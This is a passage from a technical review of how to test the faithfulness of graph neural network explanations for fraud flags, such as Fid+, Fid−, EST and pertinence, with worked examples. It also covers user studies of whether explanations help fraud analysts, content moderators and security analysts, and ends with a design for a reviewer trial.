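| Address | 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | The flag doesn't depend on the address. |

The Fid+ of 0.05 warns the reviewer not to overturn the flag just because there is an innocent reason for the shared card.

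Fid+ and Fid− can also both be high. For the other account described earlier, the card and the device raise the account's score only in combination. An explanation with the card alone has a Fid+ of 0.75 and a Fid− of 0.75, which shows that the card matters but the explanation is missing the device. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, give a chemical example in which the bonds in a nitro group contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

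Some researchers combine the scores into one number, such as Fid+ minus Fid−. This difference would be 0 for the card in both accounts, even though an innocent explanation for the card removes the flag in only one of them, so a report should give both scores. It should also give the formulas, because papers use the names differently. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes Fid+ as a measure of how well the highlighted part preserves the prediction, which is what Fid− measures above. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) also calls Fid+ "sufficiency".

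### Two ways to remove a link

The formulas don't specify what it means to remove a link. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two methods. An engineer can delete the link from the graph, so that the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours, or keep the link and set its message to zero.

Suppose a GNN averages the messages that account A receives: 0.6 from the card, 0.6 from the device and 0 from the address. The average is 0.40.

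| Removed link | Average after deleting the link | Average after silencing the message |
|---|---|---|
| Card | (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.30 | (0 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.20 |
| Address | (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.40 |

Deleting the address raises the average, so the address seems to count in the account's favour. Setting its message to zero, but still counting it in the average, changes nothing. The two methods would always agree if the GNN added the messages instead of averaging them.

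Di Mauro and colleagues ranked links with each removal method and then tested every ranking with both. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and GNN type for which the methods can differ, each ranking scored higher on fidelity when the test removed links the same way the explainer had. An explainer can therefore look more faithful than its rival because it uses the same removal method as the test. The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer, appearing in four of the 11 combinations.

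Deleting a link suits a reviewer who wonders whether it is a mistake, because a corrected database wouldn't contain it. Silencing a message suits an engineer who wants to know what that message contributed while the rest of the calculation stayed the same. Programs often store a link as two arrows, one in each direction, so if a test removes only one, messages can still travel the other way.

### Graphs the classifier has never seen

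Like all deletion tests, fidelity scores can require running the classifier on graphs unlike its training data, where its output may be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with molecules in which a group of three atoms causes mutations. To calculate Fid−, an engineer has to give the classifier only the two bonds of this group, although the classifier was trained on whole molecules.

The effect can reverse the ranking of two explanations. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a GNN that correctly recognised a house-shaped pattern in a larger graph. The GNN gave "house" a probability of 0.21 when its input was only the house, and 0.70 when its input was a less relevant part of the graph. Fid− would therefore rank the less relevant part above the house as an explanation.

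Fraud classifiers can have the same problem. If every account in the training data had at least one device, nobody knows how far to trust the score of 0.80 for account A with only a card. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* notes that evaluations often neglect this. Tai and colleagues point out that a poor fidelity result may come from the classifier handling altered graphs badly rather than from a flaw in the explanation.

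Zheng and colleagues propose tests that remove only some of the links at random and average the results over many draws. With the settings in Azzolin and colleagues' 2026 paper, robust Fid+ deletes each highlighted link with 10% probability, and robust Fid− deletes each of the other links with 90% probability. The altered graphs stay closer to real ones, but the tests can miss evidence that other evidence can replace. For account A, robust Fid+ would delete both the card link and the device link in only 1% of draws and exactly one of them in 18%. The average drop would be 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.02, even though the pair is the correct explanation.

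Other remedies require training another model. Wu and colleagues train a program to generate realistic surroundings for the highlighted part, then run the classifier on the completed graphs. The result depends on how realistic those surroundings are. Di Mauro and colleagues mention a method that retrains the classifier on reduced graphs, but the retrained classifier isn't the one that raised the flag. A simpler check is to find real accounts that resemble the reduced graph, such as accounts with a card and no device, and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

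### Why the scores disagree

An explanation's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that two sufficiency scores for the same explanation can differ by as much as the scale allows, even if the tests differ only in which changes to the graph they permit. Necessity scores have the same problem.

They also compared the explanations of three models on synthetic graphs. One sufficiency score replaced the surroundings of the explanation with those from another graph and deleted some links. A model called LECI scored 81 on this measure, and GSAT scored 78. When the score only deleted links, GSAT led LECI by 84 to 82. These gaps are small, but a company could still pick the score that favours its own product, so a published faithfulness figure means little without the settings used to compute it.

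Some scores also stay the same when an explanation includes irrelevant items. If the explanation for account A contains the card, the device and the address, Fid+ is 0.75 and Fid− is 0, just as they are without the address. Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fid+ never depends on the number of irrelevant links in an explanation, because calculating it involves removing the whole explanation at once. They propose deleting a fixed number of highlighted links instead. If two items are deleted at random, an explanation with only the card and the device loses both, and the classifier's score drops by 0.75. With the address included, only one of the three possible pairs contains both the card and the device, so the average drop is (0.75 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.28.

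The new score also worked on a trained model. When the researchers enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the score fell from 54 to 34. Robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, so it did not penalize the larger explanations.

Comparing explanations with human annotations avoids the need to alter graphs, but it measures whether an explanation looks plausible to people, not whether it matches the model. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) show the difference with images of digits. They coloured two patches of each image to give away the answer, then trained two models to highlight only the digit. The highlighted parts matched the digit with a score of 99%, so a reviewer comparing them with human annotations would have rated the explanations as excellent. But when the researchers swapped the colours for those of another digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to under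 4%, which shows that the models were relying on the coloured patches.

### Testing the scores on explanations known to be wrong

Earlier researchers mostly checked faithfulness scores against human annotations or explanations that they gradually randomized. The 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues introduces a benchmark of explanations that are wrong by design. They trained three self-explainable designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four tasks. The training rewarded correct answers but also pushed the relevance scores of certain uninformative nodes towards 1 and all other scores towards 0.

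In the graphs of red and blue nodes, the models had to highlight the green or violet node. They had to highlight background pixels in digits, a comma or full stop in texts, and, in molecules, the carbon or hydrogen atoms, which reveal little about the answer. The explanations closely matched these instructions in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was never more than two percentage points lower than with normal training, so the models must have used evidence that they didn't highlight.

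The researchers then used each faithfulness score as an inspector that accepts or rejects explanations. A sufficiency score rejects an explanation if any change it tries alters the prediction:

rejection rate = (1/N) × sum over N explanations of [ 1 if some permitted graph G′ changes the prediction, otherwise 0 ]

An explanation fails a necessity score if any change leaves the prediction the same. Each score could use up to 50 changes per explanation, except Fid+ and Fid−, which each allow only one. In yes-or-no tasks, an output between 0.4 and 0.6 also counted as a changed prediction, because the model had become highly uncertain.

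Since all the explanations were wrong, a perfect measure would reject nearly all of them. The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates among the three models. The last row is the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which the researchers proposed.

| Score | What it changes | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything else | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
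| Robust Fid− | Deletes random links elsewhere | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swap | Replaces everything else with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust Fid+ | Deletes random highlighted links | No links to delete | 61–75% | 61–65% | No links to delete |
| Fixed deletion | Deletes a set number of highlighted links | No links to delete | 44–55% | 53–57% | No links to delete |
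| Counterfactual fidelity | Alters the relevance scores | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| EST | Removes any mixture of other nodes and links | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Robust Fid− has rates near zero for coloured graphs because it deletes only links, so the number of nodes of each colour stays the same. The swap score also has rates near zero for these graphs because it takes its replacement from a graph with the same correct answer, so the same colour usually stays in the majority.

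Necessity scores have a more basic problem, which is that an explanation can pass the test even if it has little to do with the question. If a classifier receives only a green node as a code for "no", removing that node changes the output, so the node counts as necessary. Azzolin and colleagues therefore consider necessity scores unsuitable for finding this kind of failure.

A score could also get a high rejection rate by rejecting every explanation, good or bad. The researchers checked for this by training models to highlight all the relevant evidence, such as every blue node in a graph with a blue majority. A good sufficiency score should accept these explanations. The swap score rejected 35–93% of them and counterfactual fidelity rejected 7–93%, so some of their high rates in the table probably reflect a tendency to reject good and bad explanations alike. EST rejected only 1–7%.

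The benchmark covers deliberate errors by self-explainable models. Post-hoc explainers can make other mistakes, such as leaving out one of two sufficient causes. The rejection rates don't show how well the scores would detect those mistakes.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST keeps the highlighted part R in place and adds back different portions of the rest of the graph. It records the largest change in the model's output:

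EST(R, G) = maximum of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

G′ is any graph that contains R and lies within the full graph G, and d measures the difference between two outputs. A result of 0 means that the output is the same for every G′. EST uses the maximum because an average could hide one large change in output among many small ones.

A large graph has too many possible G′ to try them all, so the program samples them. It always keeps the explanation itself. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same for the remaining links outside it, and runs the model on the result. In the benchmark, it repeats this process 50 times.

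An example graph has three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. The model described earlier uses the violet node as a code for a blue majority and the green node as a code for "no". Its classifier outputs 1 if it receives the violet node, 0 if it receives the green node and 0.5 if it receives neither.

| Graph the model receives | Red | Blue | Node the extractor looks for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
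| Full graph | 3 | 2 | Green | 0 ("no") |
| Green node alone | 0 | 0 | Green | 0 ("no") |
| Everything except the green node | 3 | 2 | Green, which is missing | 0.5 (uncertain) |
| Green node and the two blue nodes | 0 | 2 | Violet, which is missing | 0.5 (uncertain) |
| Green node, two blue nodes and violet node | 0 | 2 | Violet | 1 ("yes") |

The green node passes Fid− because the model still outputs "no" when given only that node. It also passes Fid+ because the output becomes uncertain without it. But it fails EST. When EST adds back the two blue nodes alongside it, the output moves to 0.5, which counts as a change. Adding back the violet node as well flips the output to "yes". The model was evidently counting red and blue nodes.

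Random sampling easily exposes this failure in such a small graph. Of the 64 ways to add back the other six nodes, 12 leave more blue nodes than red, so each draw has a 3/16 chance of exposing the code. In a graph with 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the chance of finding a blue majority in 50 draws is less than 1 in 10,000. This probably helps explain why EST missed about half of the wrong explanations for coloured graphs. With more draws, EST's rejection rate for GSAT on this task rose to about 65%, while the other scores improved little or not at all. An engineer who suspects that colour matters can expose the code in a single run by removing all the red nodes.

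EST also worked on a model that nobody had manipulated. In one run of SMGNN on the coloured graphs, Fid− accepted all the explanations for "no", which consisted of green and violet nodes, while EST rejected 99% of them.

The test can reject a faithful explanation if one of the altered graphs is so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier misclassifies it. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider rejecting a faithful explanation less harmful than trusting a wrong one.

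EST also can't detect irrelevant additions. An explanation that highlights the whole graph always gets a perfect 0, since there is nothing left to add back. For account A, an explanation with the card and the device scores 0 whether or not it also includes the address. An explanation with only the card scores 0.05 and the account always stays flagged, so it passes a test based on flags even though it doesn't tell the reviewer about the device. EST therefore has to be used alongside deletion tests.

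### Random explanations and repeated runs

A Fid+ of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random selection would score. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares explainers with random importance scores and finds that DeepLift, which doesn't take the graph into account, does worse than random on two datasets. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) removes a random set of nodes of the same size as the explanation. The sizes have to match because removing more of the graph tends to change the prediction more. For the same reason, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares only explanations that cover the same share of the links.

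Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, apply the idea to an explainer's whole ranking of links. They delete links from the most to the least important until the prediction changes, and compare the score at each step with the score when links are deleted in random order. Their measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order gives the lower score. They treat 0.5 as the chance level and recommend a pertinence of at least 0.6.

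GNNExplainer's rankings of links averaged between 0.48 and 0.60 on four types of task, hardly better than chance. Input×Gradient, a fast method that multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, averaged between 0.83 and 1.00. Some of the researchers work for a bank or an organisation that fights financial crime, but none of the datasets concerned fraud. The researchers advise organisations to repeat the pertinence test on their own data.

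The chance level of 0.5 can be far too high for small cases, because ties count against the explainer. A perfect ranking for account A is card, device, address. Deleting in that order gives a score of 0.80 after one deletion and 0.10 after two. Many random orders also start with the card or the device, which produces ties. Averaged over all six possible orders, the perfect ranking has a pertinence of exactly 0.5, while a random ranking would average only about 0.20. A team should therefore calculate the chance level for its own cases.

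An explainer also has to give similar results each time it runs. Nerini and colleagues measured the stability of GNNExplainer's link weights at 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Di Mauro and colleagues found that its rankings often correlated only weakly between runs. Running the search for up to 1,600 steps didn't reliably stabilize them.

Both findings can be true, because nearly equal weights can swap ranks. Suppose one run gives the card a weight of 0.50 and the device 0.52, and the next run reverses them. The stability measure would be 0.98, but a reviewer who sees only the top item would see a different record each time. Teams should compare both the weights and the records shown to reviewers across runs.

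### A test procedure for a team

1. **Fix the settings.** For reviewers, the most useful tests measure whether the flag changes, delete links completely and treat each card or device as one item. The team should save these choices with the results.
2. **Choose the flags.** Nerini and colleagues recommend 50–100 cases for a first assessment and 200–500 before regular use. The sample should include scores just above the threshold as well as high ones.
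3. **Try the tests on known answers.** Engineers can build a few graphs for which they know how the model decides, and write both complete and deliberately wrong explanations for them. If the tests can't tell these apart, their results on real flags aren't worth much.
4. **Calculate Fid+ and Fid−.** The team should record both scores for each explanation, and whether the flag survived each removal.
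5. **Compare with random explanations.** The random selections should have the same size and come from the same receptive field. If there are only a few items, engineers can test every possible selection. Otherwise, 30–100 random ones should give a reasonable estimate.
6. **Run EST.** After 50 random draws, engineers should try changes that they choose themselves, such as restoring all the devices but none of the cards. They should also restore evidence in the account holder's favour.
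7. **Investigate failures.** Engineers should look for real cases that resemble the altered graph and check the classifier's accuracy on them. If there are none, or if the classifier is unreliable on them, the result is inconclusive.
8. **Remove padding.** Engineers should delete the highlighted items singly and in combination. An item that makes no difference in any combination doesn't belong in the explanation.
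9. **Repeat the explainer.** If the selected records vary over five runs with different random starts, engineers should repeat steps 4 to 8 on the pooled set.
10. **Decide what to show.** If an explanation passes, the reviewer should see it with the results of the deletion tests. If it fails, the screen should state that the reasons for the flag are unknown and list any relevant records separately. The team should repeat the procedure whenever engineers retrain the classifier or the data changes substantially.

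## Testing whether explanations help reviewers decide

Even a faithful explanation may not affect a reviewer's decision, and researchers have rarely tested this with professionals. Two of the most careful studies, on payment fraud, involved the same three analysts but reached different conclusions.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations at an online retailer. A model made of many decision trees gives each payment a risk score, and analysts review the payments about which the model is uncertain. Three professional analysts worked through 1,300 past payments of this kind. At first they had only the data on each payment, then also the score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and in green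 if they lowered it. The researchers compared three ways of calculating these contributions: LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

| What the analysts received | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
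| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

Jesus and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and speed, but it isn't clear that the explanations caused either. Accuracy with explanations was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher than with the score alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it was still lower than with the data alone. Explanations made analysts significantly faster than the data alone, but so did the score without an explanation. The three explainers also gave quite different reasons for the same score. LIME and TreeInterpreter, for example, shared only 23.5% of their listed features. But accuracy was similar with all three, as one would expect if the reasons had little influence.

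The researchers had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using payments the analysts hadn't seen before and keeping the real fraud rate of 15%. They let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and used 500 payments for each of seven conditions. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

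### Counting the money

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main outcome, because some mistakes cost the retailer much more than others. Their measure is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

revenue lost = [ (β + δλ) × value of honest payments declined + α × value of frauds approved ] / [ (1 + λ) × value of all honest payments ]

The analysts and past data provided rough values for the four constants. An honest customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one (λ = 3). A customer whose payment is wrongly declined abandons the purchase half the time (β = 0.5) and leaves the retailer for good a tenth of the time (δ = 0.1). An approved fraud costs three times its value (α = 3), since the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraudsters. Declining an honest payment of $100 therefore costs $80, approving a fraudulent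 one costs $300, and the possible revenue from an honest payment is $400.

Suppose three analysts each review the same ten payments of $100, nine honest and one fraudulent. The possible revenue is 9 × $400 = $3,600.

| Analyst | Mistakes | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Declines one honest payment | 90% | $80 / $3,600 = 2.2% |
| Q | Approves the fraud | 90% | $300 / $3,600 = 8.3% |
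| R | Declines three honest payments | 70% | $240 / $3,600 = 6.7% |

Analyst R makes three times as many mistakes as Q but costs the retailer less. In the study itself, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any arm. If fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, that analyst would also have lost about 13% of the revenue.

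| What the analysts received | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
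| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, whereas it had made them less accurate in the earlier study. It didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost, because most of the mistakes it prevented were wrongly declined payments, which cost less than the other kind. The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

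Adding an explanation to the score didn't significantly change revenue lost, accuracy or escalations with any of the three explainers, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by 14 to 16 seconds. Random features did about as well as real explanations. The analysts did feel more confident, giving their confidence the top rating in 36% of cases with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

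The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With about 75 frauds in each arm, a comparison between two arms would reliably detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more in the share of frauds caught. The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so they had more practice by the time they received explanations. Practice would normally make them faster, which makes the slowdown more convincing. But some of them checked the values in the explanations more thoroughly than they might have at work, which may have exaggerated the slowdown.

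In interviews afterwards, one analyst described giving up on explanations that didn't make sense, and another double-checked each one. They wanted reasons they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and they wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been.

### Faster decisions by content moderators

Explanations did save time in an experiment at the social platform Snapchat. For *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues recruited 25 professional moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a generic one that described the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had a structured one that marked and labelled the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be labelled "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" would be labelled "dehumanising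 comparison".

Structured explanations saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds, after the researchers adjusted for post length and each moderator's speed. Over seven and a half hours of reviewing, that would save about 33 minutes. Generic explanations made no difference to speed (0.02 seconds, with a margin of error of 0.32), and most moderators looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind changed accuracy significantly.

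The effect varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, nine became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all started the experiment with structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

People wrote the explanations, and most were correct. The researchers avoided machine-generated ones because the best model then available scored only about 53% on a measure of how well it reproduced the human annotations. They also simulated some errors. A tenth of the posts didn't break the policy but had an explanation claiming they did, and another tenth broke it but had the wrong words marked. The study therefore shows what good explanations can achieve, and a real system with more errors might save less time.

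### How far the results apply to graph explanations

None of these experiments tested explanations of a GNN. The fraud model used a table of features, and the moderators judged single posts. Some of the findings should still apply, because they concern reviewers more than models. Any explanation takes time to read, so it speeds up review only if it saves more time elsewhere. Reviewers can also gain confidence from an explanation of a GNN without making better decisions.

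Explanations may help reviewers of graph-based flags even though they showed no benefit in fraud detection. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts relied on the same signals, so that the explanations contained little new information. A reviewer of account A, by contrast, might never open the record of the banned account C, which is two links away, and a graph explanation can point the reviewer to it. But a plain list of all accounts within two links would also include account C, so an experiment has to separate the benefit of seeing the neighbours from the benefit of the explanation.

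Reviewers of graphs may save less time than the moderators did for other reasons too. A moderator can check a marked word at a glance, but checking a shared device means opening two sets of login records. The flags were correct for 90% of the posts, while reviewers confirmed only 62% of flags like the one on account A. Explanations of GNNs may also be wrong much more often than one time in five.

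*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested graph explanations on people but didn't ask them to review anything. The paper distinguishes two qualities that resemble sufficiency and necessity. An explanation has high simulatability if it is small and the GNN's prediction from it is close to the prediction from the full graph. An explanation has high counterfactual relevance if removing a small part of it changes the prediction a lot.

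Liu and colleagues chose five scientific papers from a citation network and made two subgraphs for each, one with high simulatability and one with low. They then made two smaller versions of each subgraph by removing different parts, one with high counterfactual relevance and one with low. Ten people with experience of searching for papers saw the graphs along with charts of the GNN's predictions. They rated how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction, how important each removed part seemed, and whether they would accept the subgraph's prediction in place of the original.

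Acceptance was much higher when simulatability was high, and higher still when counterfactual relevance was high too. Participants also found a part more convincing as a cause when removing it changed the prediction more. These results support showing a reviewer both the score from the displayed evidence alone and the score with that evidence removed. The support is limited because participants could see in the charts how similar the predictions were, so their ratings partly measured how well they read a chart. All 100 ratings for each question also came from the same ten people, none of whom had to decide whether a prediction was correct.

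### When a wrong explanation is persuasive

An explanation can convince a reviewer that a wrong flag is right. Researchers call this over-reliance, and most of the evidence for it comes from people without professional experience.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, write two arguments about each tweet, one that it was hateful and one that it wasn't. Online workers then rated 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Harmless tweets averaged 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an argument that they were hateful and 2.73 with an argument that they weren't. For hateful tweets, an argument that they were harmless lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57.

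Wang and colleagues estimate that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure is probably too high. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three workers who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who hadn't. Some of these majorities would have differed even if nobody had read an explanation, especially because the researchers deliberately included many tweets that had divided earlier annotators. The shifts in the average ratings are stronger evidence.

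When people saw both arguments side by side, the average ratings hardly changed. The long pairs of arguments, which averaged 173 words, led to fewer misclassifications than the short ones. But 69 of the 300 people who received the long pairs didn't scroll far enough to read them completely.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with planted errors. The study asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the section of the law that each post broke. One group received a single suggestion with a short justification, a second received arguments for and against several sections, and a third received no help. Each person in the first two groups received correct help with one illegal post and wrong help with another.

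| Help from the AI | Correct choice when the AI was right | Correct choice when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Showing arguments for and against, instead of a single suggestion, greatly reduced the damage from the AI's errors. It may have made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, although that difference could be due to chance, and the typical decision took 236 seconds instead of 204. On these figures, showing both sides leads to more correct decisions overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If it were wrong 38% of the time, as flags with scores similar to account A's are, people would be right in 79% of cases with both sides and 71% with a single suggestion. The exact numbers wouldn't apply to professional reviewers, but frequent false flags strengthen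 the case for showing evidence on both sides.

People were most easily misled when the AI suggested a section close to the correct one, such as the section on incitement to crime instead of the one on hate speech. They noticed the error more easily when the suggested section had nothing to do with the post. Showing both sides didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, or make them less likely to demand the removal of a post when the AI had suggested an overly broad offence.

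An explanation can also help people notice that an AI is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American admission test for law schools. They got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its predictions. With the explanations, they also corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, more than with any other form of help. However, an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a reviewer who reads that account A's owner is evading a ban can't check this from the text alone.

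There is less evidence on professionals, but it is somewhat more reassuring. In the study by Calabrese and colleagues, wrong explanations didn't significantly affect the accuracy of the moderators, who could read the whole post and knew the policy well. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts recognised that the fake explanations were worse and rated them much lower.

In that study, however, analysts caught only 29.9% of frauds when they received irrelevant features, compared with 49.3% when they saw only the score. The researchers describe the results as very similar, but with about 75 frauds in each arm, chance would produce a gap this large in only about 2% of comparisons. The researchers made many comparisons, and the analysts approved more payments in the later stages anyway, so the gap justifies further tests but doesn't prove harm.

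### Recent studies of security analysts

Security analysts do similar work to fraud reviewers. They receive alerts about possible attacks on a computer network and decide which ones are real. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 students. Each person judged four simulated alerts per style.

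| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 s |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s |
| Confidence, with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 s |

In Rajhans's study, people read the written reasons quickly, but novices sometimes trusted them too much. Explanations of what would have changed the recommendation led to more accurate decisions than written reasons did, but took the most mental effort. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any style was better than none. It also had only 96 decisions for each style, and Rajhans describes its advice as preliminary.

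*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people without professional experience were 21.1% more accurate with its help and took 24% less time. The assistant supplied the suggestions and the evidence together, so either could have caused the improvement.

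In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts at work in a university's security centre for 14 months. During the last four months, analysts could use an AI assistant that gathered evidence on an alert and drafted a report. They reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. Analysts used the assistant more after the researchers made its evidence easier to verify, for example by adding screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The estimated savings depend on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes, and analysts may have reused output that was incorrect. Banstola and colleagues state that controlled experiments weren't feasible in this setting.

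*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how such displays affect analysts' decisions, particularly where some errors are more serious than others. There appears to be no published controlled trial of graph explanations with professional moderators, fraud analysts or security analysts.

### A trial that a team could run

A marketplace can test its own explanations on past flags. It should use cases whose true outcome is known from a full investigation or a successful appeal, not just from the first reviewer's decision, which the flag may have influenced. The mix of correct and wrong flags should match what reviewers see in their normal work. With past cases, the marketplace can also show reviewers fake explanations without risk to account holders.

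| Arm | What the reviewer receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The account's records and the score | The starting point |
| 2 | The same, plus a plain list of everything within two links | Compared with arm 1: does access to the neighbours help? |
| 3 | The same as arm 2, plus the explanation | Compared with arm 2: does the explanation add anything? |
| 4 | The same as arm 3, but with randomly chosen links in the explanation | Compared with arm 3: does it matter which links the explanation contains? |

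Every reviewer should work in all four arms, in random order, starting each arm with about 20 practice cases. Every case should also appear in all four arms, with a different reviewer each time. That way, differences between reviewers or cases can't be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome should be the average loss per decision, using weights the marketplace sets before the trial for suspending an honest account, clearing one that breaks the policy, escalating a case and using a minute of a reviewer's time. The marketplace should also report these four components separately, because an explanation that leads reviewers to confirm every flag would catch more offenders but also suspend more honest users. Reviewers' confidence is worth recording mainly to check whether it rises when their decisions don't improve.

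**Planted errors.** The natural mix already includes wrong flags with faithful explanations. The team also needs some faulty explanations, so it replaces a small share of those in arm 3 and compares the decisions with other reviewers' decisions on the same cases with sound explanations. Near misses deserve the most attention. For account A, the team could plant the following errors:

| Planted error | Mistake it might cause |
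|---|---|
| The explanation cites the address, which had no effect on the score | The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the address and overturns a correct flag |
| It shows the card but leaves out the device | The reviewer accepts an innocent reason for the card and stops looking |
| It reports the ban on account B but not that the ban has ended | The reviewer counts outdated evidence against the account |
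| It claims that one person owns accounts A and C | The reviewer treats an assumption as a fact and suspends the account |

Reviewers should know in advance that some explanations are faulty, and learn afterwards which ones. The warning may make them more careful than usual, so the trial could underestimate how much they over-rely on explanations in daily work.

**Sample size.** Suppose reviewers in arm 1 correctly overturn 70% of wrong flags, and the team wants to know whether another arm does better. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of wrong flags needed in each arm is about

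n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If 38% of flags are wrong, the total number of decisions is much larger:

| Improvement to detect | Wrong flags per arm | All flags per arm | Decisions in four arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 85% | 120 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 760 | 3,050 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 3,280 | 13,100 |

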